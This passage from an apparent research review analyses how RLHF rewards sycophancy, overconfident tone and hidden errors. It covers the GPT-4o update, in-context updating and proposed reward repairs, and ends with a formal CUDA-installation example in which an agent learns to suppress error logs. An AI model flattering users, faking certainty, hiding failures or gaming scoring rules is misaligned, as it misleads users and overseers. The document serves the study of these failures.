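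P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices and there is unlimited data, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals B. The gap of 0.5 in the example arises when raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Few people would call that preference flattery, but it produces a policy that agrees with a false belief 76% of the time. If false agreement kept all six points in Sharma and colleagues' regression, raters would prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time. The gap would then be 0.24, which at β = 4 would raise agreement from 30% to 53%.

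The statistic B averages log-odds instead of counting how often raters prefer agreement, so the reward model can learn to score agreement lower on average even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose that for nine out of ten agreeing answers, raters choose the answer over a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they choose it only 2% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.892, or about −0.02, so agreeing answers get a slightly lower average score than corrections.

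Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Raters might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no set of scores can reproduce that. When the model doesn't fit, B can be positive while the learned gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the gap is at least B minus an allowance for how badly the model fits. If every preference on mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90%, and the fitted probabilities are off by two percentage points on average, the allowance is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. A B of 0.5 would then guarantee a gap of at least 0.28.

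The bias that B measures depends on the prompt and doesn't favor one side of a debate. Raters could prefer answers that call climate change a hoax when the user thinks it is one, and answers that say it is real when the user is worried about it. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both groups of users would not remove this bias, because the reward model would learn to favor agreeing with the user in both cases.

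It is less clear why raters would favor agreement. They may think it kinder to agree with the user, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that looks right to them. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person certainly holds the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that reward models built from such ratings, and policies trained on those models, are more sycophantic than ones built from independent raters' ratings.

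### Measuring the gap in public reward models

One study tested how often reward models favor agreement. The researchers took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' evaluation set and added either a mistaken guess from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to an answer already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and to correct the user. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

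Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so corrections scored higher on most prompts. Agreeing answers scored higher about equally often with all three reward models, so the larger models were no better. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer.

These percentages are rough, because the two instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed. An instruction to support the user could also produce more confident or encouraging prose, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts also have no false belief to correct, such as one in which a user asks for the assistant's favorite color and guesses blue.

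The researchers next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on prompts where they had scored lower. Part of this result is guaranteed, since the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers, and the best-of-N formula is exact. But the gap was measured on answers that another model had been instructed to write, so it might not have carried over to answers the tested model gave without such instructions. It did, so the gap can serve as a warning sign before training.

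They also compared the model before and after RLHF, and it was more sycophantic afterward over the whole set of prompts. This can happen even if most prompts favor correction, because the total depends on the size of the changes as well as the number of prompts that go each way. The same reasoning can explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. A reward model may favor agreement on some prompts and correction on others, so the net effect varies with the prompts and with the starting policy's existing responses.

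### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

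The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes had weakened the main reward signal, which OpenAI said "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

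The covariance formula shows how this could happen. When a developer adds two weighted rewards, the average score gap of the total is the weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward has a gap of −0.4, so it favors correction, and the reward from thumbs data has a gap of +0.6. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total gap is −0.2 and training reduces agreement. With equal weights, it is +0.1 and training increases agreement, although neither reward has changed. If OpenAI's account is right, it is also evidence against the idea that every learned reward favors sycophancy, because the main reward discouraged it.

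Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own prompts, which is the situation Shapira and colleagues single out in their conjecture. The episode fits the conjecture but cannot confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account of the episode, offline evaluations missed the problem, and testers had instructions to check tone and style but none specifically about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but positive reactions in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users, outweighed their doubts. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage. These all reflect or depend on approval, so a model that had learned to win approval without being more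 accurate would pass.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Agreement is often the right response, so a study that counts all agreement as a fault will overstate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, classified users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on before examining which answers people preferred. It used three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' pairs, crowd workers choose between answers as if the requests were their own. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment has raters from five countries. A language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user).

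Their measure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

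The overall preference for agreement is modest, and in all three datasets the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference is also for agreement with true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally prefer it. But they note that a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims might still learn to reward agreement whether or not the claim is right.

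Even a small preference for agreement can matter, because optimization can strongly amplify a small gap. And the preference is not small for invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts. It is about seven times as large there as in HH-RLHF. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict this difference, though the overall figures for the two datasets differ slightly in the opposite direction. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

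Replacing raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that lead a judge to favor sycophantic answers and found 20, including empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasized them. The effect is small given that the researchers picked the values to produce it, and values drawn at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Without any training, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

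### Sycophancy as misplaced trust in the prompt

That last result suggests that some sycophancy depends on how models use the information in their context. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, develop this idea into an alternative to the approval explanation. They study factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognize as false. In their view, the model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight.

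Researchers gave four current models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Claude, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models often switched to the wrong option when the claim came from the user. But they switched far more often when the same claim came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, and the effect grew with the source's stated record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. If the models were only seeking the user's approval, they should have sided with the user.

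Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also varied who would see the answer. In one condition the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both. This is evidence against the idea that models work out who is watching and adjust, but it is limited because the researchers told the model in both conditions that its score depended only on factual correctness. It is also weak evidence about the effects of training, since a habit that developed because raters rewarded it could easily persist when no rater is present.

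The two accounts are compatible because one describes how a reward changes the frequency of a behavior and the other describes how the behavior works once the model has it. RLHF might increase sycophancy by teaching the policy to give users' claims more weight. In one of the new results, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so part of the effect may be specific to the user. The in-context account does, however, challenge the inference that a model that agrees with a false claim is trying to please the user.

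Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less likely to accept a credible source's suggestion. In a further comparison, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those questions the added claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, because it adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that warned models about sycophancy reduced both kinds of updating.

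Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested whether sycophancy and accepting claims from outside sources depend on the same weights. In each of two small open models, they set to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from outside sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, which suggests that the two behaviors share some weights but not all.

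The researchers found no consistent sign that the same mechanism also produces inflated praise for a user's work or validation of a user's moral views. It therefore may not explain much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, where the complaints were more about flattery and emotional validation than about wrong answers to factual questions.

### Removing the incentive

If the problem is a gap in scores, a developer could subtract it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia ask for the policy that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, but that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary RLHF produces it when the reward includes an agreement penalty:

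corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y), for prompts that contain a false belief

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it corrects, and the size of the penalty is

λ(x) = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5 × β), so λ is 0.5 for every β. Agreeing answers then score 0.5, the same as corrections, and agreement stays at 30%. If corrections already have the larger average weight, λ is zero and the reward doesn't change. The researchers also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief, because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation. This version limits agreement only on average.

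This result is theoretical, and the researchers did not train a policy with the penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty only stops agreement from rising, so a starting policy that is already sycophantic will remain so.

A more serious difficulty is that the penalty requires a developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Users often imply their views without stating them, and an answer can endorse a view by omission. Any automatic detector will make mistakes, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia warn that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit those mistakes. If the detector also penalizes agreement with true claims, the policy may become stubborn, a problem seen in the in-context experiments. A developer who could reliably identify false beliefs would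 already have much of the information needed to reward correctness directly.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) replace the learned reward with the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. This method, from 2004, is designed to get honest answers from a group when nobody can check them. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the group will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Here, the group consists of many answers that one model gives to the same true/false question while a user presses for one side.

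With the weights that the researchers use, the reward has two parts:

- **Information score:** ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share), where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.
- **Prediction score:** zero for a perfect prediction of the group's answers, and negative otherwise.

Suppose the user insists a false statement is true. Six out of ten responses say "true" and four say "false", but all ten include a prediction that 75% will say "true". "False" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "true" is less common than predicted and scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Every response also loses 0.05 because its prediction is inaccurate. The four honest responses therefore total about 0.42 and the six sycophantic ones about −0.28, even though the sycophantic ones were the majority. One reason this can work is that the predictions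 already account for what the user wants to hear, so an answer that merely repeats it is unlikely to be more common than predicted.

On the researchers' true/false benchmark, the training cut the share of answers that flipped under user pressure from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. It did about as well as two methods that train on correct answers, and better than a third, but needed considerably more computing. Neither figure measures whether the trained model would still accept a justified correction.

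The method may also not work for the reason the theory gives. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic answer receives a lower reward than an honest one on average in a very large group, provided that the responses behave like rational agents with private evidence and shared prior beliefs. Yet a related method that uses no predictions also reduced sycophancy, while one with similar guarantees of honesty did not. The researchers conjecture that the benefit comes from giving rarer answers a higher reward. "Honest" here means faithful to what the model believes, so the reward doesn't favor correcting a misconception that the model shares with the user. The method also relies on counting how often each answer occurs, and advice or an essay has no simple true-or-false answer to count.

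## Why does sounding certain raise the score?

A language model can sound certain in answer to any question, even when the user has revealed no view to agree with, and it doesn't have to invent evidence to do so. If a model claims to be 95% sure but is right 60% of the time, readers who trust the claim will accept wrong answers they might otherwise have checked. Overconfidence may therefore also result from learning to persuade. But it may also have causes that don't involve an audience, so the evidence from reward models needs to be compared with results from training in which nobody's approval affects the reward.

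### Identical answers with different confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test for reward models in which one answer in each pair is better. They added a line to each answer stating a randomly chosen confidence from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with a high number (7 to 10) than to the copy with a low one (0 to 3), whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its original pair. When the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

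The researchers also asked two language models for their confidence on a multiple-choice test, before and after preference training with RLHF for one and DPO for the other. The models' stated confidence varied widely before this training and was mostly high afterward.

High confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't match it. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping answers according to stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. A model that always claims 90% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 30 points. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in several ways. These are its results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, when it answered without reasoning first:

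| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 41.1% | 46.1 points | 87% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 46.5% | 42.5 points | 89% |
| RLHF with some prompts that ask for confidence | 44.1% | 54.8 points | 99% |
| The same prompts, retrained reward model | 47.0% | 39.9 points | 87% |
| Some prompts that ask for confidence, adjusted reward | 44.6% | 34.9 points | 79% |

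The last column adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives the exact average if the model is overconfident in every group.

Ordinary RLHF reduced Llama's calibration error on four of the six tests run this way, including TruthfulQA, where its stated confidence rose a little but its accuracy rose more. This doesn't fit well with Leng and colleagues' summary that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, though the error did rise slightly on five of the six tests for their other model, Mistral 7B.

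The damage was clearest when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence number. The reward model scored these numbers along with the answers, and after training Llama claimed near-certainty about almost everything. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a right answer originally had a higher number than a wrong one 61% of the time, counting ties as half. After this training the figure was 50%, so the numbers no longer helped a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The prompts mattered because training can only increase a trait that some of the policy's answers already show, as in the amplification formula for sycophancy.

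### Two repairs to the reward

Leng and colleagues' first repair, PPO-M, retrains an existing reward model on answers with random confidence numbers attached. The training loss for each pair is

−ln σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − ln σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the Bradley–Terry probability for a score difference of z. The loss falls when the better answer scores higher with a high number and the worse answer scores higher with a low number.

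PPO-C, the other repair, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and then computes

reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of recent scores) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores one point above the running average. A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward, and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below the average, the signs are reversed.

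On all six tests of Llama's direct answers, both repairs brought the calibration error below its levels before RLHF and after ordinary RLHF. The largest improvement was on CommonsenseQA, where PPO-C reduced the error from 21 points to 5. Scores on a general test of conversation stayed close to those of ordinary RLHF.

Neither repair uses the correct answers, which makes them easier to apply but limits what a model can learn from them. Both reward high confidence in answers that raters or the reward model judged to be good, so a wrong but convincing answer earns more if it also claims certainty. PPO-C's reward is also linear in s, so an honest 70% is never the best choice. The policy earns the most by claiming full confidence when its expected score is above average and no confidence otherwise. On TruthfulQA, the PPO-C model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better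 than chance. Its calibration error was lower there because it claimed less confidence overall.

### Raters mark down doubt

People usually express confidence in words, not numbers, so a test with phrases is closer to ordinary use. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply. The model gave plain openings, such as "It's", the highest average score (4.03), followed by emphatic ones, such as "I'm certain it's" (0.82), and hedged ones, such as "I think it's" (−1.86).

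The comparisons used to train this reward model show a similar order of preference. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues found a bias against uncertainty, although they had expected a preference for emphasis.

The reward model seems to have learned a stronger version of this bias than the raters had. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that 99.7% of raters would choose the plain one, but the actual raters only mildly preferred it. Some of the difference may come from the test itself, because the replies stopped before naming any city, and a reward model trained on complete answers may score such fragments strangely.

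A penalty on doubt can still produce emphatic models when the prompt requires some signal of certainty, because a plain statement is then not an option and emphasis scores better than hedging. Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots from 2023 to signal how certain they were about multiple-choice questions. The answers contained emphatic phrases more often than hedges, and 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 families went from using more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF to using more emphatic phrases after it. When the prompt didn't ask for a signal of certainty, only about 5% of answers contained one.

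A policy that only drops its hedges will sound certain to people, even without emphatic language. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the openings of an AI's replies and asked whether they would rely on the AI's answer or look it up. When the opening was plain, people chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

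People can learn from feedback, but overconfidence has lasting effects. In another experiment, participants saw whether each decision to rely on the AI had been right. Early on, one group saw five confident wrong answers, and another saw five hesitant right ones. In later rounds, when the AI's signals were reliable again, the first group decided correctly 86% of the time and the second group 98%.

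### Why raters might do this

An assertive tone can make errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the crowd workers who looked for errors. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without tone instructions, although the researchers found fewer.

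This is closer to evidence of persuasion than a reward model's scores could be, because people formed false beliefs about which answers were accurate. But the evidence has weaknesses. The researchers served as their own experts, and they note that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. They also excluded refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction.

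Another part of the study suggests a further reason why expressing doubt lowers the score. Workers rated answers for overall quality, and refusing to answer lowered the rating more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. An honest "I don't know" can look like a refusal, which workers can notice without effort, whereas they have to do research to find a factual error.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raises ratings, since better answers may justify a more assertive tone. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. This is at most weak evidence that RLHF caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways.

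### Overconfidence without a modeled human

If overconfidence came only from learning to please an evaluator, it should disappear when a program checks the answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading encourages bluffing by itself. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then

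expected score of guessing = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and the expected score of admitting ignorance is 0. Guessing wins at any chance above zero, even one in a thousand. Nobody has to find the guess convincing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded in this way and gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the question. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and not answering is better. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

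This argument explains why a model would guess, but not as fully why it would call its guess certain. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that trained three small models to answer mathematics problems and questions about supplied texts, and to state their confidence in each answer. One reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Of the rewards designed not to encourage deliberate errors, this one generally produced the most overconfident models, even though the training involved no reward model or rater. Tan and colleagues attribute the one exception, a single combination of model and dataset, to badly formatted answers.

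The result shows that overconfidence can persist even when the reward doesn't model human judgment, but it is not a perfect control. A correctness-only reward gives an answer the same score whether the model states 50% or 100% confidence, so it neither encourages overconfidence nor corrects it. Earlier studies cited by Tan and colleagues found that models are often overconfident before this kind of training. At least one of the three models was also instruction-tuned, and its developers may already have trained it on human preferences, so some of its confidence could come from that earlier training.

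Other evidence suggests that a model's starting point matters. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Pretraining penalizes a model according to the probability it gave to the text that came next, so overconfidence increases the penalty. However, these measurements concern the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options, and a model can assign well-calibrated probabilities and still describe its answers as certain.

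### Making honest confidence pay

A proper scoring rule is a reward under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts it from the reward for correctness:

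- **Right answer:** 1 − (1 − c)²
- **Wrong answer:** −c²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c²

This is highest when c equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
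| 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The correctness-only reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, c. The Brier penalty lowers the expected reward when c is above or below p, the probability that the answer is correct. At the best choice, c = p, the expected reward is p², so the model still gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

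Both parts of the reward, correctness and the Brier penalty, are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan and colleagues' models learned to do this, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Doubling the Brier penalty also favors deliberate errors on hard questions. If a model has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for an honest attempt is then p × (2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, while a deliberate error with zero confidence earns zero. On the hardest questions in one dataset, accuracy was 21% with the correctness-only reward, 20% with the ordinary Brier penalty and 10% with the doubled one. The ordinary penalty produced well-calibrated models without much loss of accuracy in most of the tests.

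*RL-ARC* (October 2026) also subtracts the Brier score from a correctness reward. It uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

A model with well-calibrated confidence can still leave its uncertainty out of its prose. DeVilling (2025), in the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar*, describes a model that is 60% sure when the steam engine was invented but states the year without qualification. Even if that confidence is accurate on average, a reader who sees only the year has no reason to doubt the answer. DeVilling attributes such confident language to RLHF and calls it structural indifference to truth rather than deception. This probably overstates the case, because Sharma and colleagues' regression showed that raters give truthfulness some weight.

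The Brier penalty also requires someone to know whether the answer is right, so it cannot help with the tasks where developers most need a learned reward.

### How much of this needs an evaluator to please?

Most of the overconfidence in Leng and colleagues' Llama model was present before RLHF, when its calibration error on TruthfulQA was already 46 points. Training against the ordinary reward model with prompts that asked for confidence changed the error by between −1 and +9 points across the six tests, with an average increase of about 3. The reward model's contribution could be larger than these changes indicate, because Llama's confidence was already near the maximum on some tests and could not rise much further. The examples used for its earlier fine-tuning may also have had a confident style that people had approved.

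The learned reward probably affects wording more than a correctness check does. A correctness check gives "It's Paris" and "I think it's Paris" the same reward, so it can't explain why "I think" would be penalized. The reward models tested by Leng and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues did give lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. A learned evaluator therefore helps explain why models stop sounding unsure, although a human-like evaluator isn't needed to explain why they guess or why their overconfidence persists.

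This penalty on hedging could arise even if raters weren't fooled by tone. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 53% of emphatic answers were right, against 32% of hedged ones. Raters who always chose the right answer would therefore still reject hedged answers more often, and a reward model that cannot check facts would learn to use hedging as evidence of error. That inference is reasonable until the policy responds by removing hedges from its wrong answers too. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters also have a bias of their own, but don't show how much of the penalty it explains.

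An experiment could separate these causes by starting from a base model with no preference training and asking it for answers and confidence on questions with known solutions. Researchers would train copies of it with three different rewards:

- a program that checks correctness;
- a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers;
- a reward model trained on the same pairs, with the answer key making the choices.

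Researchers would measure hedging, guessing and stated confidence before and after training, and compare the three copies at similar accuracy and similar distance from the starting model. If all three became equally overconfident, there would be little reason to attribute this to an evaluator. If both reward models increased confidence more than the program did, scoring confidence as evidence of correctness would be enough to explain the difference. Only a further increase under the reward model trained on people's choices would suggest that the raters themselves had a preference for a confident tone. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues called for a comparison on equivalent base models. Leng and colleagues and Tan and colleagues have since tested learned rewards and correctness rewards separately, but they used different models and questions, so their results cannot be compared directly.

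## When does a model learn to look correct instead of being correct?

Raters can see and respond to agreement and confidence in an answer, but they often lack the evidence to judge whether it is right, such as an error that was never logged or a passage they had no time to read. Mathematical work has identified conditions under which RLHF favors looking correct over being correct. An experiment with human evaluators seems to show this happening, but critics who reran part of it dispute the cause.

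### What RLHF learns from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* models a policy that knows everything that happened and an evaluator who sees only part of it. The evaluator considers each course of events that could have produced what they saw and judges by the average:

apparent value = average true value of what might have happened, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs

The evaluator then chooses between two attempts according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent values as the scores. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns these apparent values (up to a constant), and RLHF optimizes for the policy with the highest average apparent value. Unlike real people, this evaluator has no biases and calculates averages carefully, so any failure predicted under these assumptions comes from missing evidence alone.

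In one example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the driver adds 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure subtracts one more point than a visible one, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

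After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Suppose that an evaluator who sees this log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. Its apparent value is

0.5 × (1 − 6) + 0.5 × 1 = −2

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and looks like −4. Hiding the failure therefore makes the outcome look two points better while making it one point worse. The table gives the average value of each method in this case, and in another where CUDA is harder to install and the evaluator is more suspicious:

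| Method | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When success is likely, the agent should log its errors, but RLHF teaches it to hide them. This is called *deceptive inflation*, where the policy looks better than the truly best policy because the evaluator overestimates it more. The term describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, whether or not the policy intends to deceive.

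When the next installation is unlikely to succeed, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious evaluator would assume the short log was hiding a failure, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that fails nine times out of ten and to log the failure. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up true value so that the evaluator will underestimate its performance less. The researchers compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

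These examples follow from a general result. For any policy,

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose no policy both looks best and is truly best. The policy that looks best then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. RLHF must therefore produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

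### Suspicion and its limits

Whether a model benefits from hiding errors depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. If hiding errors carries a penalty of r points, it looks better than logging them whenever suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% for r = 1. In a test using a reward model learned from a simulated evaluator's choices, the computed best policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly at the predicted threshold.

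A trusting evaluator can also reward the wrong behavior. In another of the researchers' examples, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. An evaluator who takes the lack of a message as success gives credit for an installation that may not have happened, so the policy learns to skip it.

An evaluator who knew the policy would be much harder to exploit. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, a log that shows only the driver always means a hidden failure. The evaluator should then value that log at −5, below the −4 of a visible failure, so hiding errors would score worse than showing them. The researchers show that apparent and true value agree on average for any policy if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly. The same holds for the rational judge described earlier when the prosecutor's reward is the judge's stated probability of guilt. The failure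 therefore requires an evaluator who lacks evidence and whose beliefs do not adjust to the policy. A frozen reward model trained on the judgments of hurried raters meets both conditions.

As suspicion rises past 83%, the best-looking policy switches abruptly from always hiding errors to never hiding them. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that such jumps can occur when different behaviors earn nearly equal rewards, because a tiny change in the reward can then change which behavior is best. A bonus for varied behavior makes the policy change gradually, but reduces the reward somewhat. Ties are especially likely when an evaluator cannot check facts. Such an evaluator gives a right answer and a wrong one the same score if their arguments are equally good, so a slightly more convincing argument for the wrong answer puts it ahead.

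Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator missed. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, the researchers gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, and in three of them it found the best policy. It failed in a version of the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices reflect only the average value of these two outcomes, so a reward that strongly favors suppressing errors can fit the choices as well as the true reward does. More comparisons of logs would not help. Nobody has a complete list of a real rater's beliefs, but the researchers prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward when there is no such ambiguity.

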